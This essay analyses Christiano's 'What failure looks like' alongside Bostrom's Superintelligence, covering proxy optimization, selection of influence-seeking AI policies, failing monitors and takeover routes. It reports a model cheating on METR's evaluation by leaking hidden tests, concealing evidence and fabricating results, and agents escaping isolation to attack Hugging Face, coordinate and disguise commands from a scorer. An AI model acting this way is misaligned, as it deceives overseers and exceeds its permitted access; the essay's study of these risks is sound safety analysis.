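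2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best result is about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. Suppose people start with 3 of each, a total of 6, and maximize happiness alone because beauty is hard to measure. They end up with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so the total falls to 4.25. If they had started with 2 of each, the total would have risen from 4 to 4.25. Whether the proxy leaves people worse off therefore depends on how well they were doing before and how far the neglected things can fall. The result also holds only in the long run, and the model doesn't show how long that is.

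One of the remedies Neth considers is for people to stop optimizing whenever life seems to be getting worse, then look for a better proxy. They would need a reliable sense of whether things are improving overall, though they wouldn't have to measure everything they value. In Part I of "What failure looks like", Christiano expects increasingly sophisticated manipulation to take that sense away.

### One powerful machine or many modest ones

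In chapter 8 of his book, Bostrom describes a similar failure that he calls perverse instantiation, in which a superintelligence finds a way to satisfy the criteria of its goal that violates the intentions of the people who set it (p. 120). If the goal is to make them smile, it paralyzes their facial muscles into permanent smiles. If the goal is to make them happy, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centers of their brains. The machine may understand that nobody meant this, but its goal is only to make people happy (p. 121).

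The automated police force satisfies the literal wording of its goal in the same way. The main difference is that Bostrom's machine is powerful enough to impose its solution on everyone, so its makers get no second chance. In Christiano's society, a police department hides some of its failures while a company misleads some of its customers, and each act resembles misconduct that people already know how to punish. People get many chances to correct the systems, and they lose control only if their corrections stop working.

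Surprise also matters less in Christiano's account. Carlier and Davidson (2020) point out in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that the older story depends on designers failing to foresee a catastrophic action available to their machine. In Part I, many people already have a vague sense that something has gone wrong, but they still can't fix it.

Donald Hobson, commenting on Clarke's essay, thought this gentler condition would be temporary, though it might last decades. He argued that if a machine optimizes almost any easily measured goal hard enough, the world that scores best will look nothing like the present one. A law enforcement system might begin with education programs and end by rewiring human brains to make people perfectly law-abiding.

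Christiano expected developers to prevent the crudest failures for quite a long time. For example, they could train systems to take actions that lead to videos people would rate as acceptable. Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected that such a system might tamper with the camera, as Christiano himself had described. Christiano replied that most routes to tampering pass through stages with hints of corruption, which a weaker AI could recognize. He thought this defense would eventually fail, but only late. By then, the videos could look fine while society had gone wrong in ways too complicated for a human viewer to understand.

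### Whether AI could strengthen human reasoning

Much of Part I depends on the assumption that human reasoning will fall behind. Shah questioned this in a comment on *What failure looks like*. He somewhat expected people to solve the Part I problem by default, because they could use increasingly capable AI systems to improve their own reasoning.

An assistant that did this would have to help people figure out what is true, which Christiano considers hard to measure. If its developers scored it on how well informed users felt, it might learn to make users feel less uncertain without adding to their knowledge, a contrast Christiano also draws. Shah's remedy therefore requires at least partly solving the problem it is meant to solve.

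But a partial solution might be enough, because many answers are easier to check than to find. A city official might never discover that a longer form was driving victims away, but could confirm it in an afternoon once an assistant had suggested it. People could use assistants this way even if they didn't fully trust them. Christiano's pessimism is more convincing for questions where checking the answer is nearly as hard as finding it, such as whether a reform will leave society better off in thirty years.

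Shulman thought that a society halfway between success and failure would be unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as manipulation from maximizing clicks on Facebook. If they had already lost the power to do this, they would lose nearly all control over the future. If he is right, the long decline described in Part I would instead be quite short, and most of the danger would depend on how good the first capable assistants were.

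### Whether this is an ordinary principal-agent problem

Economists describe delegation as a principal hiring an agent, whose interests may differ from the principal's. Because the principal can't observe everything the agent knows and does, the agent can often get a little more than the job would otherwise pay. Economists call this extra gain an agency rent.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson argued that Christiano's fear doesn't fit what economists have learned about relationships between people who delegate work (principals) and those who do it (agents). He found it plausible that losses from delegation grow roughly in proportion to its benefits. In an invented example, delegated work is worth 100 and agents keep 10, leaving principals with 90. If AI raises the value to 1,000 and agents keep 100, principals get 900. People would end up worse off only if the losses grew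 much faster than the benefits, and Hanson knew of no research supporting this.

He added that economists typically assume agents are perfectly rational, in effect infinitely smart, and still find that agency rents are modest. He asked readers to picture a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help managing a kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable advisers, and suspected the child would do better.

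Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario implied enormous agency rents, and he said it didn't. He expected people to become richer in absolute terms unless there was a conflict, but to have a smaller share of influence over the future. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off but could harm them if the two countries came into conflict.

In the invented figures, the tenth that human agents keep still belongs to people. If machines kept it and used it for their own purposes, people would have a competitor for the first time, even if agents took no larger a share than before. If the machines also reinvested their part faster than people did, their share would grow. Hanson acknowledged this concern about machines accumulating capital but did not think it was the one Christiano had raised. Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's reading reasonable,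 since Christiano's post gives the impression that life will get worse.

They also found that the economic research could not settle the matter, because it deals with the size of agency rents and hardly addresses what agents later do with them. After extensive searching and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. The models Hanson draws on usually assume that both are perfectly rational, so they offer little guidance about a principal who is less rational than its agents, like a child on a throne. The models' results also vary greatly with small changes in the assumptions.

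Stuart Armstrong, who discussed the example of the young ruler in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, had also pointed out that these models assume somebody can enforce contracts. Carlier and Davidson gave this less weight because they expected people to stop using AI systems that broke agreements with impunity. One of their readers doubted that people would stop, since they might accept small losses for larger gains.

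The size of the rents is an open question that matters to Christiano's case as he explained it to Carlier and Davidson. More complex tasks are harder to monitor and tend to produce higher rents, but developers can easily copy AI systems, and competition among the copies could push rents down. If the systems earned almost no rents, they would gain little influence this way.

Ben Garfinkel made perhaps the most difficult objection for Christiano, which Carlier and Davidson report in a footnote. Since the Industrial Revolution, societies have used more proxies and optimized them more heavily, yet life has kept getting better. This counts against any claim that optimizing proxies must soon do more harm than good. Christiano can reply that people understood their institutions well enough throughout this period to repair them. He also predicts that the early years of his scenario will look prosperous,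 so his account is hard to test until rather late.

### Evidence from reward hacking

A machine learning system is reward hacking when it earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Some cases involve no manipulation. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a model that scores answers might learn to favor length because long answers are often informative. Training against those scores would then produce longer answers that are no better. The paper's experiments were not expected to show adversarial effects, in which a model actively manipulates the measure, because their models were too weak.

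Models have since become capable enough to interfere with their own tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the time. It gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies the task ruled out. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer.

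METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. When it counted cheating attempts as failures, its usual practice, it estimated a task length of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. The estimate rose above 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, when it excluded them. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It also cautioned that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

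The three estimates show how much a measurement can depend on whether cheating is caught. METR inspected what the model had done and noticed that its measure was failing, as people do in step 5, but none of its ways of treating the cheating gave a reliable figure. It was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so overt, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But it warned that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might only have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. A developer who kept whichever version of a model triggered the fewest alarms would be scoring it on a proxy for honesty, much as the city scored its police on a proxy for safety.

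Some of this behavior also appears in more ordinary work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, OpenAI tested the model on real coding tasks from its own employees. In about 1 task in 400, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services or making up research results. OpenAI said the model was overeager and read instructions too permissively. This category is much broader than reward hacking, and the rate is much lower than METR's difficulties might suggest.

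These findings support the early part of Christiano's argument. Capable systems find ways to raise a score without doing the job, and they do so more inventively than the models of 2022 could. METR's failure to get a reliable figure for one model is only weak evidence for the later part, in which people can no longer repair their proxies and the systems in place oppose reform. A developer has a commercial reason to fix a coding model that cheats, because customers want software that works, but a police department whose figures look excellent may have no such reason to fix its system.

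METR also had the advantage of testing a model on tasks with known answers. A city has no such answers to check its statistics against when it wants to know whether its streets are safe. Evidence about the later steps would have to come from institutions that had used these systems for years, and from independent checks on their results, like the interviews in which New York's police officers put the fall in crime at half the official figure.

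## Selection and the source of the machines' goals

The city in the policing example chose its system's goal, though badly, but Part II of *What failure looks like* is about machines whose goals nobody chose. Christiano expects these goals to emerge through selection, which keeps whatever does well by some standard and discards the rest. Bostrom also relies on selection in the middle of chapter 11 (pp. 167–176), where employers and markets determine which digital minds multiply. His machine workers are as willing as they look, while some of Christiano's machines might only be pretending.

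### Willing workers and mindless outsourcers

Bostrom doubts that it would matter much whether machine workers were legally free (p. 167). A free worker on a subsistence wage spends all of it on necessities, and a slave's owner would pay for the same necessities. If a law raised wages, investors could copy workers who were content with the minimum or who would choose to hand any extra pay back to their owners, and these workers would keep their legal rights but use them as their employers wished.

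Employers could delete workers as easily as they copied them (p. 168). A firm might start many extra copies for a busy afternoon and delete them that evening. It might also erase a tired emulation every night and load a rested version saved earlier. The emulation would lose its memory of the day, which would make it unable to write a book but would hardly affect its work as a shop assistant.

Bostrom leaves open whether these workers would enjoy their lives (pp. 169–171). Employers would favor minds that liked work, and emulations would not suffer injuries, but it is unclear whether happy minds would work harder than unhappy ones. Hanson objected in the discussion below *Superintelligence 18* that a low wage is nothing like slavery. He said emulations would feel no pain, hunger or cold unless they wanted to, and their virtual surroundings would look luxurious to people today. Another participant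 replied that if luxuries distracted emulations from work, minds indifferent to comfort would outcompete them. Hanson thought comfortable surroundings needn't be distracting. They disagreed about how much of what makes life good would survive if it added nothing to output.

Competition might eventually do away with individual workers altogether. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, had already described how this could happen in a scenario he called "The Mindless Outsourcers". Engineers learn to isolate parts of uploads (his earlier term for emulations) and connect them to parts of others. An upload that needs its accounts done buys time on a specialized arithmetic module. It hires another module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually one to make decisions about its personal life. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so they earn more and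 spread.

Some uploads would rather do their own thinking. Bostrom compares them to hobbyists who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans, and he expects more efficient uploads to outcompete them. The economy could end up full of intricate, highly intelligent structures, none of them conscious. This could happen without anyone intending to eliminate consciousness, because each upload would only be trying to save money on the next task.

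Bostrom did not predict this outcome. He conceded that the most efficient arrangement might be roughly a human mind, for example if a mathematics module worked well only with a language module built to match it. But he saw no strong reason to expect this. Human minds may be a good design only for brains that cannot copy their parts or exchange large amounts of information directly.

In a second scenario from the same paper, the workers stay conscious but do only repetitive work, aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". This is close to Part I of Christiano's post, in that an entire civilization works to improve a number. Bostrom was skeptical of the hope that play and art would survive because they are hard-to-fake signals of ability, like a peacock's tail.

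Ten years later, Bostrom carried the outsourcing scenario into chapter 11 with few changes. He repeated the comparison with knitting (p. 172) and again described the result as, in a sense, an uninhabited society (p. 173). He also stated explicitly that the hobbyists lose out if resources flow from less efficient participants to more efficient ones (p. 172). Secure property could stop that flow, so a hobbyist who lived on investments, like a member of the cautious clan in the earlier illustration, could go on knitting indefinitely.

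The 2004 paper and Christiano's post also both allude to T. S. Eliot. Bostrom introduced his scenarios as ways for the world to end "not with a bang but a whimper", and Christiano named the two parts of his post after the same line. Christiano could have taken the line directly from Eliot, so this is poor evidence that he borrowed it from Bostrom. Bostrom listed a self-improving AI with a badly conceived goal among the bangs and gradual selection among the whimpers, whereas in Christiano's post selection leads to the bang.

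### How training could produce influence-seekers

Christiano expects influence-seeking patterns to dominate any large system where they appear, unless competition or deliberate suppression holds them back. The rest of his argument is about how machine learning might introduce such patterns and why people would find them hard to remove.

In machine learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what a system observes. Christiano supposes that training will eventually produce policies that understand the world in detail and can adapt their behavior to reach specific goals. If one of these policies had the goal of gaining influence, performing well would help it do so, since developers deploy the policies with the best results.

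Erich Grunewald, a commenter, suspected that this was circular. Training responds only to scores, so he didn't see why it should favor whatever brings influence. Christiano replied in the comments on *What failure looks like* with the example of a policy that wants paperclips in the very long run. The policy could reason that it needs a good score now to make paperclips later, and would therefore get one. Training would keep the policy because of its score, regardless of its motive.

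Human evolution shows the same gap. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, but most people don't much want to leave as many as possible. As Bostrom pointed out in 2004, a man who wanted that would donate to sperm banks as often as he could. Selection by one standard can produce minds that care about other things. Christiano calls Part II an instance of "optimization daemons", a term for optimizers that arise inside a larger selection process and have goals of their own.

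Another commenter, John Maxwell, doubted that the danger would arise in this way. He cited an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing game by collecting bonus items instead of finishing the race. He argued that if pleasing the developers were the best route to influence, the boat should have finished the race so that they would leave the game running. He expected a boat with a far more detailed model of the world, including its operators, to behave much the same. Christiano replied that he was mainly worried about influence-seeking that emerges inside a system through selection, rather than a system that receives a goal and then discovers that influence would help. The boat is an example of a system pursuing a badly chosen score, so it fits Part I better than Part II.

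How often training would come across influence-seekers is the weakest point in the argument, and Christiano admits that he doesn't know. His reason for alarm is that a wide variety of goals could lead a policy to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Among policies capable enough to matter, let the odds be the number of influence-seekers for each policy that pursues the intended goal. Then

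odds after selection = odds before selection × (share of influence-seekers that pass ÷ share of intended policies that pass)

Suppose there are 900 influence-seekers and 100 policies with the intended goal (the numbers are invented). If all of them pass the test, the odds stay at 9 to 1, because the test has removed only incompetent policies. But some policies with the intended goal may get it slightly wrong and fail, while influence-seekers only need to predict what the developers reward. If half of the intended policies fail this way and all the influence-seekers pass, the odds rise to 18 to 1.

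Selection could also leave influence-seekers in the minority. Jan Kulveit, a researcher who commented on the post, suggested that influence-seeking might take more computation than simply doing the job. If developers also selected for policies that used less computation, and only a tenth of the influence-seekers passed, 90 would remain alongside 100 intended policies. Kulveit compared this to how human minds seem to keep their own influence-seeking patterns in check, though he didn't know whether it would keep working for much more capable systems.

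Christiano finds some reassurance in the fact that real training gradually changes successful policies rather than picking finished ones at random. A policy might learn to do roughly the right thing while it was still too simple for influence-seeking to earn a good score, and so it would already have a decent goal by the time it could scheme.

Christiano answers that "roughly the right thing" leaves room for improvement. For example, a bookkeeping system with a good but imperfect idea of what accurate accounts are could raise its score by learning more about accuracy. It could also raise its score by caring slightly more about whether its reviewers will keep using it, which would make it attentive to whatever they check. If both changes improve the score equally, training does not favor the honest one. The strength of this reply depends on how good the early goal is and how long training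 continues after the system becomes capable of strategy, and Christiano gives no figures for either.

Christiano thinks it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it.

### Why suppression might fail

Once influence-seekers exist, people may try to detect and remove them. Christiano calls such efforts "immune systems" and says they work only if the people or programs suppressing an influence-seeker know more than it does.

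Suppose a company runs 90 honest assistants and 10 influence-seeking ones, and its inspectors catch 8 of the 10. The two they miss are the ones best able to pass inspections. If the company then gives the most important work to the assistants with the best inspection records, those two may rise above honest assistants that never thought about the inspections. Christiano fears this pattern. When people give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for gaining influence.

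An inspector who understood the assistants better than the assistants understood the inspections could avoid this problem, for example by examining their reasoning or testing them in situations they could not anticipate. Christiano expects people to lose this advantage as machine learning systems become more sophisticated than humans. People would then have to automate the inspections too, and training could produce influence-seeking inspectors.

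Christiano thinks the same problem could arise not only in a single program but also in an economy of interacting agents, or among engineers who design an automated company by trial and error. He suggests that developers might reduce the risk by avoiding end-to-end optimization, in which they train a whole system on its final results without understanding the steps in between. But once influence-seekers have appeared, a messy economy gives them more opportunities than a simple one would, so developers have to apply his remedy early.

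### What survives from chapter 7

Christiano's claim that many goals lead to influence-seeking has a clear predecessor in chapter 7 of Bostrom's book. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis (p. 107). He then argues that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate aims useful, which he calls the instrumental convergence thesis (p. 109). These aims include self-preservation, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources (pp. 109–114). For example, a machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips could both use more computers.

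Bostrom uses this idea to predict what a superintelligence would do once it had a goal, while Christiano uses it to suggest which policies a search is likely to find in the first place. Christiano's use requires a further assumption about training. Influence-seeking goals might be far more numerous than intended ones, but training could still rarely reach them if it strongly favored simple policies or policies close to what it had already rewarded. He presents the number of such goals as one reason to be scared, and without evidence on how training searches, the argument can support little more than that.

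Chapter 7 also helps to explain why the machines in chapter 11 are so compliant. Bostrom lists three ways to predict a superintelligence's goals (p. 108): its designers may have succeeded in giving it a particular goal, it may have inherited the motives of a human original, or it may pursue intermediate aims that are useful for most goals. The emulations in chapter 11 inherit their motives from the humans they copy, and employers choose which humans to copy. Bostrom notes that the artificial workers he describes exist after the transition to superintelligence, when people have presumably perfected their methods for choosing a machine's motives (pp. 167–168).

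Christiano assumes that people haven't perfected such methods. His machines aren't copies of particular people either, so their behavior can be predicted only from the tendency of many different goals to favor influence. This is probably the largest change between chapter 11 and Part II, and it affects nearly everything else about how selection works in the two accounts.

| | Bostrom (2004 and 2014) | Christiano (2019) |
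|---|---|---|
| What spreads | Minds that work willingly and cheaply, and later modules that may not be conscious | Policies that score well, some of which may seek influence |
| What selects them | Employers who copy good workers, and competition between minds | Training algorithms and engineers, and later the wider economy |
| How fast | Seconds to copy a worker, years to train a good one, and an unstated period for outsourcing | No stated time for influence-seekers to appear, but removing them could quickly become very difficult |
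| Where goals come from | Human originals, or designers who can choose a machine's motives | Whatever the search finds that earns a good score |
| What people might get wrong | They may select profitable traits that are not worth having | They may mistake good performance for the intended goal |

In Bostrom's scenario, an employer who wanted a cheerful, undemanding worker would get one, so a machine that did its job and asked for nothing would confirm that selection had worked. The harm would come from what the market demanded. In Christiano's scenario, a developer might see the same behavior and have no way of telling what goals the machine had or whether selection had worked.

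### Whether Part I needs machines with goals of their own

Christiano first mentions systems that understand the world and pursue specific goals in Part II, so some readers took Part I to be about simpler tools. One writer on the AI Alignment Forum listed Part I among the dangers from narrow AI systems that aren't agents, meaning they don't plan toward their own goals. But the writer was skeptical, arguing that a system would have to plan about as well as a person to hide a police force's failures for years from people trying to expose them. A narrow tool couldn't do this, the writer thought, and a system that could would be a misaligned agent of the familiar kind.

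Christiano replied that he hadn't meant to say anything about narrowness or agency, and that the systems in Part I could understand the world perfectly well. Humans do the trial and error, because people who don't understand how a system works can only keep the systems whose results look good. He described Part I as the case where people get what they measure and Part II as the case where they don't, and expected the real world to be some mixture of the two. The writer then added a note saying their reading was apparently not what Christiano had intended, and no longer fully endorsed the section.

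One of the writer's objections still applies under the corrected reading. A machine that understood the world this well could also understand an instruction in ordinary language, so its developers might teach it to do what people mean. Christiano answered that a system could understand a request without being motivated to fulfill it. It could learn to follow the spirit of its instructions, or it could learn to do whatever the person giving them would rate highly. Both lead to the same behavior when the raters judge correctly, so good ratings do not show which one the system has learned. As Christiano acknowledged, it is an empirical question how systems extend what they learned in training to longer and less familiar tasks.

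Part I would be much milder if the systems were narrow. Donald Hobson described such a world in a comment on the original post. A system that controls a city's traffic lights might learn to send cars in circles, because moving cars don't count as part of a jam, but it would not break into another city's traffic system. People would notice and correct most such tricks, and each public scandal would slow the adoption of similar systems. He did not expect the result to be much worse than modern capitalism.

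Clarke also thought people's prospects depended on how general the systems were. A narrow system with a daily target can mislead people in small ways before the day ends. A more general one could split a reform movement by drawing its members' attention to different issues, cut the funding for research on better AI, or undermine the movement's leaders. In reply, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that the narrow version wouldn't last. Companies and states gain a lot from systems that can make long-term plans about open-ended problems, so each has an incentive to build them even if everyone loses in the end.

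Christiano later connected Part I more closely to Part II. In a remark quoted in a comment on *What failure looks like*, he said that he considered catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" a kind of misaligned power-seeking, and that power-seeking was the main way the problem would become permanent.

The process in Part I can therefore begin without machines that have unintended goals. A police system can mislead a city just by lowering reported crime as instructed. Competition and dependence might keep the system in place for a long time. But the more Christiano relies on active resistance to explain why people could never recover, the more Part I depends on systems that plan to protect their objectives.

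### Robot armies and the Vox summary

Carl Shulman worried that Christiano's wording had led readers to imagine something too gentle. He quoted Dylan Matthews's summary for the news site Vox, which described the first scenario as human irrelevance, with people as agents of the machines they had made. In Matthews's version of the second, society broke down because its automated systems had failed, and the surviving machines were very good at persuading people. Shulman thought readers would conclude that neither scenario involved robot armies taking control of the world.

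He traced part of the misunderstanding to the word "influence". Matthews took it to mean influence over other people, such as an entrepreneur needs to win over investors. In Christiano's argument, it means anything that helps a system grow in power and numbers. Selection favors systems that tend to grow in this way, for the same reason that living things are adapted to survive and spread. Such a system has a motive for conflict with humans when conflict would bring it more power.

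Christiano agreed, and said that control of the military was a central example of what he meant. He still preferred "influence" to "power", partly because it was less likely to start an argument about what power is. He also corrected a passage where Matthews said that pursuing influence might make AI systems worse at their intended tasks. Christiano said the real problem is that influence-seeking systems would eventually come into conflict with humans and might be much more capable.

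Christiano thought robot armies mattered in Part II of the post but weren't a short-term concern in Part I, where the only problem is specifying goals. He thought developers could probably build systems that avoided killing people, and that optimization daemons were the only reason to worry about an AI killing everyone. But even after a Part I failure, he expected a robot takeover fairly soon, perhaps within about a year, because technology would be advancing so fast. He accepted that his phrase for the end of Part II, "lots of obvious destruction", was an understatement.

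The two also disagreed about what to emphasize. Shulman wanted readers to know that events would lead to AI systems controlling the means of force, while Christiano wanted them to focus on the earlier period when people could still change course. He feared that a story about killer robots would make the problem look easier than it is, because developers might think they only needed an objective that ruled out killing.

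Kosoy doubted that an army was necessary. She could imagine machines taking control mostly through persuasion and disposing of humans as an afterthought, with people doing much of the fighting among themselves. Matthews's emphasis on persuasion was a poor account of what Christiano meant by influence, but persuasion could still be one way to gain it.

Shulman also sketched an outcome that would be multipolar in Bostrom's sense. AI systems might take over the United States and China, including their robot armies, while Japan's AI systems stayed under human control. If the three countries were closely enough matched, AI-run and human-run states might both survive. The machines' goals would then have different sources in different countries. Neither Bostrom's chapter nor Christiano's post explores this possibility.

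### The Hugging Face incident

An attack by AI agents at OpenAI in July 2026 is hard to classify as either a failed proxy or influence-seeking. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find ways to exploit software when the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them later joined the attack.

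Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. They looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to get around.

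This looks like a failed proxy. OpenAI used the score to measure its models' skill, and the agents pursued the score. An agent could behave this way without any lasting interest in Hugging Face or in power.

Other details look more like influence-seeking. The agents gained access nobody had given them, divided up the work, and researched ways to alter the records of their actions. Some also ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk, because the results would help the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would have little reason to take that risk unless it expected help in return. Perhaps training had taught the agents to value the success of agents like themselves, or had given them habits of teamwork that they misapplied.

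The instrumental convergence thesis could explain much of this even if the agents did not want influence for its own sake, because access and allies are useful for almost any goal, including passing a test. Christiano worries most about a system that performs well in order to gain influence, whereas these agents seem to have sought influence in order to score well. Observing whether such agents kept expanding their access after securing a pass would help distinguish these goals, but agents with impossible tasks had a reason to continue whichever goal they had.

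METR's evidence about motives has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also relied heavily on the written reasoning of the agents under investigation, which may not reveal everything that drives a model's behavior. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised one command as another, though every case they saw was small. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but the disguises could also mislead investigators, who read the same records. Christiano's immune systems would face this difficulty on a larger scale.

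In *What failure looks like*, Christiano anticipated that such cases would be hard to classify, writing that "there isn't a clean line" between a proxy that breaks down completely and a system that isn't pursuing the proxy at all. One of his examples is a law enforcement system that starts seizing resources and resists being shut down once people discover its bad behavior. An observer might see the same actions whether the system was protecting its statistics or its power.

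For developers, the source of the behavior may matter more than what it is called. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced this kind of misbehavior, and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the causes. If OpenAI had been rewarding its agents for outwitting scorers, it could change what it rewarded. If it found no such reward, it would be harder to dismiss the possibility that selection had produced a goal nobody asked for.

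## Why the 2019 account needs no decisive strategic advantage

Selection could fill an economy with machines whose goals nobody chose without putting any one of them in charge. In the earlier chapters of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom worries mainly about a single machine taking charge because it is too far ahead for anyone to stop. Christiano describes people losing control of their future even though no machine has such a lead. His argument depends on the gap between machines and people, so it would hold even if the best machine were hardly better than the second best.

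### From a lead to a singleton

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for complete world domination, whether or not the leader uses it (p. 78). The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage depends on the opposition, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler might have to withstand every present and future attack. A machine that killed everyone and wrecked itself might therefore never have had a decisive strategic advantage.

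Bostrom's route to domination begins with a lead over rivals. In six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union, he found gaps ranging from one month, for launching a person into space, to 60 months, for missiles whose warheads can hit separate targets (pp. 80–81). Spies and published research often helped the side that was behind. Bostrom thought an AI system might guard its secrets better than a human team, because its parts could all share one goal and none would sell information to a competitor (p. 79).

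The takeoff also has to be short enough for the lead to matter. All six gaps were longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one, so a typical lead would probably be long enough if the takeoff were fast but not if it were slow.

The leader then has to use its advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have had, or been able to get, a decisive military advantage then (p. 87). It did not use this to take permanent control of the world. He gives several reasons why human groups hold back (pp. 88–89). People seldom risk everything for a chance of more, conspirators have to fear one another, and conquest takes a lot of resources. A superintelligence might be a single agent that always wants more resources, and if it were far enough ahead, it could win without using many.

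Readers disagreed even about the nuclear example. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), reading-group notes on this part of the book, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities. Another, Lumifer, doubted that losing a few more cities would have crippled the Soviet Union, since it had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. If people can't agree in hindsight on whether a country had a decisive strategic advantage, a project might also struggle to tell in advance whether it has one.

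### What a four-month lead is worth

A lead measured in months says little until one knows how fast capability is growing. If two projects follow the same path at the same steady rate, then

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

The table applies this to an invented lead of four months.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability, as a multiple of the follower's |
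|---|---|
| Year | 1.26 |
| Four months | 2 |
| Month | 16 |
| Week | about 170,000 |

The same four-month lead could be a modest commercial advantage or an enormous gap. We can't tell which it would be for AI from the historical leads Bostrom collected, because they show how long each lead lasted but not the difference in power at the end of it.

Even an AI that is many times more capable may not be able to dominate. Capability has no agreed unit, and Bostrom remarks that if someone proved that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what it could do (p. 93). The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, questioned whether a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and humans to the gap between a human and a mouse, but Davis asked whether it might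 be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

The formula also assumes steady growth, whereas Bostrom expects growth to speed up at what he calls the crossover, the point where the system starts to drive most of its own improvement. He imagines a year-long takeoff, with nine months before the crossover and three after it (pp. 82–83). If one project starts six months ahead of another, it becomes strongly superintelligent in month 12, while the other does not reach the crossover until month 15. The two takeoffs overlap, yet the leader has three months to disable a rival that still depends on its human engineers.

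In chapter 4, *The kinetics of an intelligence explosion*, Bostrom gives a simple model of this acceleration (pp. 75–76). A system doubles its capability every 18 months until the crossover. Its next doubling takes 7.5 months, and its capability grows a thousandfold in the first 18 months or slightly less after the crossover. If a second project followed the same path four months behind, the leader would be only 17% more capable than the follower when the leader reached the crossover, and about 1.8 times as capable a year later. The race would look close during that year, but the leader would be almost 170 times as capable as the follower by the time it had completed its thousandfold growth.

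Grace pointed out in *Superintelligence 7* that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world. This suggests that the rest of the world is also improving quickly then, so a project can't count on its lead growing until it can do most of the work of improving its system itself.

Christiano joined the same discussion in 2014, when participants were considering an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant, diegocaleiro, thought this was too high because the team could target something smaller than the whole economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal wealth that others had produced. Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would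 leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also expected that an economically dominant firm would be more likely to lose its assets to force than to take everyone else's.

Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional in this respect. So five years before "What failure looks like", he already doubted that one project would overpower the rest if progress was gradual. He still had to explain how people could lose control in that case.

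### How a ruler could still emerge in chapter 11

Bostrom begins Chapter 11 by supposing that no project gained a decisive strategic advantage during the takeoff. He then asks whether one might gain it afterward (from p. 176). He first considers a second transition, a further technological leap large and steep enough to put one of the surviving powers ahead (p. 177). For example, emulations running the world might take over research and cause such a leap by inventing an AI that could improve itself.

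Two projects that completed the first transition a few days apart would be roughly equal at that point. But their researchers might then be working thousands or millions of times faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, a hypothetical three-day lead would allow as much research as humans do in about eight years. The leading project could complete the second transition before the other had started.

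Bostrom adds that if spying and copying sped up as much as research did, the follower would learn of each advance correspondingly sooner, and the extra speed would not help the leader. To help the leader, the second transition would have to be fast relative to everything else happening at the time.

A power that gained the advantage this way might also be more willing to use it (pp. 177–178). Its decision makers would be less uncertain about the result because they would be superintelligent or have superintelligent advisers. If they were digital, they could also keep backup copies, so a retaliatory strike that killed nine-tenths of their population would do little to deter them because they could restore the dead.

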